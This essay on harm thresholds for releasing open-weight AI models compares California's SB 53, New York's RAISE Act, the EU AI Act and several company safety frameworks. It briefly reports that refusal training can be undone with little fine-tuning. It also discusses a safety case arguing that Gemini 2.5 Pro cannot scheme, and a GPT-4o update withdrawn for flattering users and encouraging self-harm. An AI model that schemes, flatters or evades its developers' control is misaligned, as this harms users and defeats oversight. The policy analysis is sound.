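# Defining significant societal, physical and economic harm in decisions to release powerful AI models

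## Why the decision to publish a model depends on a definition of harm

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software or analysing images. Training produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company that trained the model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API). It can also release the model as an open-weight model by posting the weights on the internet, where anyone may download, run and modify them.

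Many policies on powerful AI advise or require developers not to publish a model's weights if doing so risks "significant", "severe" or "catastrophic" harm. Applying such a rule means deciding which losses count, how large they must be, over what period they are measured, and how much of the loss must be due to the release.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among the open-weight families, and contrasts them with models such as Claude, which customers can reach only through an API. Strictly, the developer of an "open source" model also publishes the training data and code, but many writers use the term interchangeably with "open weights". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from purely internal use, through APIs that let customers retrain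 a hosted model, to publication of everything without restriction. The important point on that scale for harm is where the weights become downloadable.

Withholding a model's weights prevents useful work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which few universities or small firms could afford. Published weights let them study such a model, adapt it to a minority language, or run it on their own machines to keep sensitive records in-house. Running a trained model costs far less than training one. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at $1.7 million to $3.4 million and the cost of running it at about $4 an hour. This difference explains much of both the appeal of open weights and the worry about them.

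### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can update its safety filters, close the accounts of abusive users, monitor for suspicious use, or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer loses all of these options once it publishes the weights.

Publishing a model's weights lets users remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate software that screens the model's inputs and outputs, and a user who holds the weights can run the model without it. Seger and colleagues note that deleting a single line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The November 2025 update to the *International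 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed such safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more robust, because the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a user can still give the model the missing information while it runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough retraining on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome.

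The developer also cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights, and nobody keeps central records of that use. Misuse may therefore go unnoticed, and investigators may struggle to trace known misuse to a particular model.

The developer also cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. If testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the old one. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual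 wrongdoers, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Seger and colleagues point out that a safety update usually removes something the model could do, so people who want that function have good reason not to install it.

A developer that wrongly withholds a model can therefore publish it the next year, with the loss of a year's benefits, but one that wrongly publishes cannot undo the decision. Better testing would only partly help. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Because developers must decide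 whether to publish weights on incomplete evidence and cannot reverse publication, they should know beforehand how bad an outcome they are trying to avoid.

### The risk-based approach and the word "significant"

Policies of publishing every model or publishing none need no definition of harm. The risk-based approach between them does, because developers may publish most models and hold back only those that could cause sufficiently grave harm. Seger and colleagues, most of them at or associated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gave this approach its best-known form in 2023, shortly after Meta published Llama 2. They accepted that openness had so far brought large net benefits in software and AI, but expected some future models to be exceptions.

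Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness helps attackers more, relative to defenders, in AI than in ordinary software. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, defenders usually gain more than attackers, because a repair is easy to write, fixes the problem completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Flaws in a foundation model are harder to locate, repairs tend to be partial, and many users never adopt them. Analysts at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judge that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attackers and defenders.

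Under the resulting rule, a developer should not publish a model, at least initially, if the model both poses "significant threats" and carries risks that outweigh the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026, develop the same idea into three zones. Developers publish models in the green zone, release those in the yellow zone in stages or to vetted users, and suspend the release of those in the red zone. Tse and colleagues also say that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specific to open weights.

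The need for a definition of harm is becoming urgent. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, a developer of open-weight models will face a similar decision by spring 2027.

Seger and colleagues are concerned with "extreme risks", which they define as risks of "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions". But "significant" is a weaker word than "extreme". A broken leg is a significant physical harm, and nobody proposes withholding a model to prevent one. The definition is also ambiguous. If "significant" applies only to physical harm, then any disruption of a key function qualifies, including an hour-long failure of card payments. If it applies to both, the reader must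 work out how much disruption is significant and which functions are key.

Seger and colleagues leave economic damage out of the definition itself and introduce it in a footnote, using figures from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023): tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Shevlane and colleagues gave these figures as examples of scale in a paper about testing, not as a threshold for deciding whether to publish a model. They also suggested an alternative measure, the degree of disruption to the social and political order, and gave as examples war between states, the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". The last example uses "significant", the word the definition leaves undefined, so it doesn't clarify what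 the word means. Shevlane and colleagues also excluded what they call structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal little about them.

Suppose that publishing a model that lets amateurs extort money from hospitals would lead to a dozen deaths and $500 million of losses a year. One reader applying the 2023 definition by Seger and colleagues would find significant physical harm and a disrupted societal function, and would withhold the model. Another would see that the losses are at least several hundred times smaller than the figure in the footnote, and would publish it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. The 2023 definition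 fails this test, because both readers applied it faithfully and reached opposite verdicts.

Seger and colleagues argued only that a line exists and did not try to draw it. They called their recommendations incomplete and preliminary, and did not claim that any existing model had already crossed the line. A loose word like "significant" also leaves room for judgement about technologies that nobody has seen yet. But it leaves that judgement to companies, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to decide, once the results are in, that the potential harm is not significant.

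### Harm, risk and capability thresholds

Writers on this subject use "threshold" to mean several different things, which an example with invented numbers can help distinguish. Suppose a model is good at breaking into computer networks, and the worry is an attack that cuts off a region's electricity.

A harm threshold sets how large a loss must be to count, such as $1 billion from a single attack. Under that threshold, a blackout that costs $3 billion would count, but a theft of customer records that costs $20 million would not. The threshold does not specify how likely the loss must be.

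A risk threshold combines the size of a loss with its likelihood. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Suppose the damage is $1 billion and the yearly likelihood may rise by one percentage point. If 200 criminal groups each try once a year to cause a blackout that does this much damage, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the yearly chance of such a blackout is about 2%. The release may raise that chance to at most 3%.

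A capability threshold is a level of ability that testers can observe, such as breaking into a replica of a grid operator's control network without human help. One sets it by working backwards from the risk threshold. With 200 groups, the yearly chance reaches 3% when the model raises each attempt's odds of success from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold should be the test result at which experts expect the model to raise the odds by that much.

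Now suppose the developer publishes the weights, and free access allows a hundred more groups to make attempts. Even at the old odds, 300 attempts a year give a 3% chance of a blackout, which uses up the allowance even if the model doesn't improve any group's chances. The company could have turned some of those groups away if it had offered the model only through an API. Tse and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open weights than for the same model when its developer keeps the weights.

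*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* reports that companies mostly use capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, because estimates of risk from AI are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack. A company that must stay under a risk threshold also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also criticize companies for tending to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm while neglecting how likely that is.

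The decision to publish depends on the harm threshold. Lowering it from $1 billion to $100 million means that many more attacks qualify, so the estimated risk rises and a weaker model is enough to exceed the limit. A footnote in Seger and colleagues shows how easily thresholds for harm are confused with levels of risk or capability. It cites Shevlane and colleagues, who measure harm in deaths and dollars, alongside a safety level from Anthropic's policy, which describes what a model can do and how far it raises the risk of misuse but gives no figure for the loss.

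### Five choices in any definition

Koessler and colleagues reviewed the limits that regulators set for aircraft, nuclear plants, ships and hazardous cargo, and used them to derive questions about scope. For a decision to publish weights, these questions reduce to five choices.

1. The kind of loss. Deaths are the easiest to count, and Koessler and colleagues warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation or social disruption merely because they are harder to measure. Some grave harms fit none of the usual headings. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a harm that neither a death toll nor a sum of money expresses.

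2. The cut-off. How much loss is enough? The answer depends partly on how widely the category is drawn, because a narrow category covers a smaller share of the total danger and so calls for a stricter limit. American regulators of rocket launches once applied separate limits of 30 in a million to flying debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

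3. The event or period over which losses are added. Seger and colleagues mention a theft of $35 million from a Japanese firm by criminals who had cloned an executive's voice. It would take nearly 2,900 such thefts to reach $100 billion, so fraud of this kind may never count if each crime stands alone, and may count if a year's crimes go into one sum. The length of the period matters as well: Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months suits the business calendar but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Since people can download weights anywhere, the area probably has to be the whole world.

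4. The causal link to the model. Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because on its own it would bring in a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only slightly. One could restrict the count to direct effects, which would include an attack by criminals using the model and exclude the hardship of workers whom AI displaces. One could also count only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. Open weights make any such test harder to apply, because the usage records that might have settled the matter do not exist.

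5. The probability required. A rule against models that "could" cause a billion-dollar loss forbids almost everything, if one takes the word literally. A rule against models that will probably cause one forbids almost nothing, and would permit a release with a one in three chance of disaster. Where to settle between them depends on which error is worse, and here the permanence of publication argues for acting on lower probabilities than a developer would need for a model it could still switch off.

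## The thresholds written into laws and company policies

Lawmakers and AI companies have been making these five choices since 2023, usually without explaining them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the companies promised to make theirs in public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central promise, which was that each company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company was not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. But the commitments set no minimum size for a severe harm, so each company could set its own or none.

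The table compares five legal definitions with those of five companies. Companies revise their policies often, so each entry includes the date of the version it describes.

| Law or policy | Harm threshold | What the model must do or enable | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023; rescinded January 2025) | "Serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety; no figure | Examples: weapons help for non-experts, powerful hacking, evasion of human control | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results |
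| SB 1047 (California; vetoed September 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number, or at least $500 million of damage | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crime by the model itself, or comparable harms | A ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (California; in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in one incident | Expert-level weapons help, a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control | Published safety framework and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
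| RAISE Act as amended (New York; signed December 2025) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act (2024) | "Systemic risk": significant impact on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society; no figure | Risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread at scale | Testing, mitigation, security and incident reports |
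| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release and, at the top level, during development |
| Anthropic (September 2023 and February 2026) | In 2023, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, given as examples | Misuse, or harmful action by the model itself | Safeguards that depend on capability; no threshold for hacking in the 2026 version |
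| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Harm at "severe scale"; no figure | Help with weapons or high-impact cyberattacks, among others | Assessment and mitigation before outside release |
| Meta (February 2025) | "Catastrophic" outcomes; no figure | Listed scenarios in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons | No release at "high" risk; a halt to development at "critical" risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Limits on how often the model may answer dangerous requests |

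The financial thresholds range from $500 million to hundreds of billions of dollars. If nobody died in the $3 billion blackout imagined earlier, its damage would still exceed the financial thresholds in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and xAI's policy, but would be only about a hundredth of OpenAI's. A Californian company with a definition like OpenAI's therefore needs a second one, because state law requires it to assess risks far smaller than those it defines as severe.

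### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

SB 53 was the first state law on frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" in one long sentence that contains two conditions. One concerns size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The other concerns the model's conduct. The loss must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and a closed list of three items comes next:

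- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk has to meet both conditions, but some summaries don't make this clear. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, lists the casualty and damage figures in one bullet point and the three kinds of conduct in three more, all joined by "or". On that reading, a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only three people, which is not the case under the statute. The law firm Goodwin (2025) keeps the figures and the conduct together but says that the definition "includes scenarios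 such as" those on the list, which presents a closed list as a set of examples.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, removes any doubt about the grammar. It states the figures first and then says that such harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the three things. However, its opening synopsis mistakenly omits serious injuries, describing catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would meet the threshold in the statute, on its natural reading, but not the one in the synopsis.

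The list of conduct excludes many harms. If a model gave hospitals wrong doses and 60 patients died, the case would meet the size condition, but the model would have done nothing on the list. The $3 billion blackout would qualify if a model planned and executed the attack alone, but probably not if a criminal gang used the model and directed each step. If the gang only chose the target, a court might decide that it exercised no *meaningful* oversight, but the statute doesn't define the phrase. Only the item on weapons clearly covers a model that helps a human wrongdoer. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to use SB 53's definition to decide whether to release a model's weights, because much of the worry about open weights is that people will download a model to misuse it.

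### How 100 people became 50

The definition was quite different two months before the bill passed, as the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows. The casualty figure was more than 100 people, and the losses could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", so the earlier definition did cover the gang.

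State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it on 5 September. Halving the casualty figure made the definition stricter, since an attack that injured 70 people would now count. The other changes made it looser, because the final text covers only a single incident and no longer includes assistance with cyberattacks. Whether the definition became stricter overall depends on the kind of attack, and for hacking it almost certainly became looser.

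Neither Wiener's office nor the committee published a reason for the change from 100 to 50. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the San Francisco Public Press asked the senator's staff why the bill was amended, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. His communications director, Erik Mebust, said of the figure, "We had to pick a number." The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways recent changes had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, but does not mention the lower casualty figure.

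The most likely explanation is that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, objected. She told Wiener at a hearing that she didn't know where he would get a hundred, that it seemed "like a lot", and that they might continue the conversation. If so, the number came down because a legislator found it distasteful. That is a respectable reason in politics, but people who borrow the figure should not treat it as a finding about how much harm society can absorb.

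### The other laws

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version, which had four categories of critical harm. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and had no money figure. Two others covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes committed by a model acting autonomously, and required either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The last covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. The bill set no number for mass casualties, so a developer would have had an exact threshold for damage to a power grid but not for an epidemic.

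The New York legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition of amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two definitions of catastrophic risk identical, so New York's casualty figure fell from 100 to 50. The amendments also removed some demanding language about causation. The two states now use the same numbers, but this is weaker support for the numbers than it seems, because New York adopted California's definition.

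The federal government never set a numerical threshold for harm. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to models that performed well at tasks posing a "serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety". It gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. These examples describe the capabilities the government feared without specifying how many deaths or dollars made a risk serious. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

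The EU AI Act also sets no figure for harm, and it covers a much wider range of harms. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. SB 53 has no equivalent to the last two. A model that led employers across Europe to reject qualified applicants because of their race could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

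The numbers in the European law determine which models it covers. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. As the California Assembly committee notes in its September analysis, the regulator may also consider factors such as the results of capability tests or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models that don't meet the numerical thresholds. None of these criteria defines how much harm is too much. Computing and harm thresholds are easy to confuse when a statute contains both, as SB 53 does. It uses 10^26 operations to determine who must comply and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the harms they must consider.

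### What the thresholds oblige a developer to do

The laws differ even more in what they require of developers than in how they define harm. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The first version of the RAISE Act contained a similar ban. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. Hochul's amendments turned the RAISE Act into a disclosure law like California's.

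SB 53 does not itself prohibit the release of any model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. According to Goodwin, the state's attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for missing documents or reports, materially false statements, or failure to follow the company's own framework. A company that found a grave risk of catastrophe, published a summary saying so, and released the model's weights the same day would apparently not violate SB 53 unless its own framework ruled out the release. The July draft would have required the company to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the final law dropped that requirement.

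The San Francisco Public Press calculates that a $1 million penalty for an event with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life. This is slightly misleading, since the penalty is for breaking SB 53's rules, not for the deaths. A company that followed every rule would owe no penalty under the law, though victims might still sue under ordinary law.

SB 53 contains a second, much lower threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes a single death or bodily injury. Theft of a model's weights also counts, but only if somebody is hurt as a result. The July draft required developers to report any theft of weights. The change is hard to defend, because a thief who posts stolen weights online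 puts the public in the same position as a developer who publishes them, and the state would want to know before anyone is hurt.

Gluck reports that developers in New York must report incidents within 72 hours and that repeat violations can cost $3 million. The amended RAISE Act forbids one kind of release, in which a large developer deploys a frontier model without having filed a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as the developer's ownership and contact details, so the ban does not depend on how much harm the model might do.

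The European Union comes closest to an enforceable threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers suit a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but for an open-weight model the Commission would have to act before the weights are published.

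None of these laws sets a different harm threshold for open weights. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both paid online services and public downloads. SB 1047 made one concession to open releases by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Executive Order 14110 singled out models with widely available weights, but only to commission a study of their risks and benefits.

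### What the companies have written

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, from December 2023, used the same order of magnitude for money but described the number of people harmed only as "many individuals". The figures closely resemble those that Shevlane and colleagues gave as examples of scale in a 2023 paper about testing, and those in the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The paper's rough illustration seems to have become something like an industry convention.

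However, capability thresholds, rather than these figures, trigger safeguards at OpenAI. In hacking, a model reaches the "High" level if, for instance, it removes bottlenecks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". The higher "Critical" level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. Neither description mentions deaths or dollars. OpenAI's staff must have judged that a model with these abilities could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and an outsider would need to see their reasoning to check the threshold.

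Google DeepMind does the reverse. Its threshold for hacking depends on how much additional damage will probably follow, whereas OpenAI's depends on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues quote DeepMind's threshold from September 2025, which a model crosses if it gives attackers enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". DeepMind doesn't say how much harm is severe. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the two companies have roughly the same danger in mind, but that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing DeepMind's threshold.

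Of the three policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, only Anthropic's dated from that year. An earlier version, 2.2, had described sophisticated cyberattacks as a potentially serious risk but postponed choosing a threshold. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the category, though the company continued to test for it. Anthropic withheld Mythos that spring, so it was evidently willing to act without a written threshold. But nobody reading the policy in March could have predicted that decision, or used the policy to object if Anthropic had released the model.

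Meta had published the weights of its leading models for years when it wrote its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. The framework describes catastrophic outcomes in words, as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, and lists specific scenarios, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. Meta will not release a model that gives significant help towards one of these scenarios, and will stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one. One scenario is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Its inclusion is unusual because the damage would come from many small crimes, which a rule limited to single incidents would probably not cover.

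xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 gives the lowest figures of the five companies: more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. To decide on release, however, xAI tests how often a model answers a set of restricted questions, and aims for fewer than one in 20. That rate is some guide to the risk from a model used through xAI's own website, but almost no guide to the risk from open weights, because users can train the refusals away.

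None of these five companies sets a separate harm threshold for open weights, but Tse and colleagues wrote their three-zone scheme specifically for open release. Anterola and colleagues suggest multiplying the harm expected from a model behind a public API by a factor that depends on the form of access. The factor would be below one for vetted users and possibly above one for open weights. The harm threshold would stay the same, but an open release would reach it sooner.

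Company policies are commonly vague about how much risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. The scores reflect only what companies have written down, and a company may well be more careful in practice. Aviation is also a demanding standard for an industry with so few accidents to learn from. But a company that adopted the best practice from each of its rivals would score 54%, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the low scores.

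### DeepMind's undefined "severe harm"

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both a good understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

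The safety case did not define severe harm. Another DeepMind paper from 2025, by Shah and colleagues, refers to "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the exact threshold open. It excludes harms that happen regularly, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and treats the permanent destruction of humanity as obviously severe. Shah and colleagues write that society should judge the cases in between, guided by its tolerance for risk, and that this "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide".

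This modesty has some merit, since few people would want an AI company to decide for everyone how many deaths are acceptable. The rule about regular harms is less attractive. If crippling attacks on hospitals happened every week because of AI, they would count as regular and therefore no longer as severe, even though they would be doing the most damage.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of a safety case that did not define severe harm. The reviewers could not assess a claim about severe harm without a definition, so they wrote one based on the RAISE Act and a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

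Their review also shows that DeepMind's argument depends on the dollar figure used to define severe harm, which DeepMind declined to give. The argument assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike's update exceeds the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, so it counts against DeepMind's assumption. Knight Capital's loss is less than half that amount, so by the reviewers' own definition it was not severe and is not a counterexample. Under OpenAI's definition, neither case would be severe, so neither would contradict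 the assumption.

Barrett and colleagues argue that, although society has reached no consensus, a developer should at least state the scale of harm its argument covers. This seems right, and it is compatible with DeepMind's modesty, since a company can write "this argument concerns losses above $1 billion" without claiming that losses of $900 million are acceptable. In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or meant it only as research, and a research paper can leave more undefined than a safety case used to justify a release. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

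### Fixed numbers or open standards

The main argument for fixed numbers is that outsiders can check them. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom. When companies' thresholds are too vague to compare, one company can adopt a weaker threshold, claim to be keeping the same promises as everyone else, and put pressure on its rivals to follow. They propose a common minimum with a shared method of measurement, and companies would be free to set stricter thresholds. Numbers also make it easier to notice when a company weakens its commitments. If a company raises its threshold from $1 billion to $10 billion, journalists will notice, but a company can raise its bar for what counts as "severe" without changing its written policy. Outsiders could detect Anthropic's omission of hacking, and the revisions that Stelling and colleagues describe as apparent weakenings, only because the earlier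 commitments were in writing.

Businesses sometimes want precision too. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained to the Assembly committee that SB 53's whistleblower protection depended on subjective terms, and asked for a "brightline threshold". The provision concerned dangers "resulting from a catastrophic risk", a term whose definition includes two exact figures. The groups evidently found these figures insufficient, because an employee must still judge whether a danger is specific and substantial.

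A precise figure can also fail to be useful, because lawmakers can write it into a statute years before anyone can tell whether a given model exceeds it. The figure of 50 people has no published justification, and no test of a model measures a number of victims. Someone must estimate that number from test results, and the estimates are so uncertain that a developer who wants to stay below 50 can probably find reasonable assumptions that lead to 45. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support one.

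Open standards avoid some of this. A regulator deciding whether a risk is "serious" can consider a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, and a developer cannot escape by keeping just under a line. The expert working group that advised Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 made a related point about which models a law should cover, urging legislators to provide for updating the numbers and for replacing the measures altogether as the technology changes. SB 53 does this for computing power and revenue but not for harm. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the list of definitions it must review does not include catastrophic risk. Unless the legislature changes the $1 billion threshold unprompted, it will stay fixed,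 and inflation will make it slightly stricter each year.

How well a vague standard works depends on who interprets it. "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act is about as vague as "severe scale" in DeepMind's policy, but the European Commission can dispute a developer's interpretation of the Act, and courts can disagree with both. When a company writes the standard and applies it to its own model without outside oversight, vagueness mainly benefits the company. The case for fixed numerical thresholds is therefore strongest for voluntary policies, although these are the least likely to include them.

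Legislation can also combine a numerical threshold with a broader clause. SB 1047 paired a figure of $500 million with a clause for other harms of comparable severity. The clause would have covered grave harms that the drafters had not thought of, and the figure would have given developers and courts a benchmark for judging severity, which the word "significant" alone does not provide.

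## Physical harm: counting deaths and injuries

Deaths are the easiest harm to count. Most countries register them, doctors record a cause, and a death is the same unit everywhere. Injuries are harder to count because they range from bruises to paralysis. Even a threshold based only on deaths leaves open which deaths to attribute to the event, so two careful evaluators can reach very different totals from the same facts.

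Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to disable the computers of every hospital in a large region for ten days. Thirty patients die during those days because treatment comes too late. Another 100 suffer serious injuries, such as lasting disability after a stroke, and 400 suffer minor ones. Over the following year, 120 more people die because the attack delayed their diagnosis or surgery. The financial damage is $400 million, which is below every financial threshold described earlier, so whether the attack counts as significant harm depends on the deaths and injuries.

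### How much an injury counts

SB 53 counts serious injuries and deaths equally, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The hospital attack passes that threshold within ten days, with 30 people dead and 100 seriously injured. OpenAI also adds deaths and grave injuries together. xAI counts only deaths, so it would count 30 victims of the attack.

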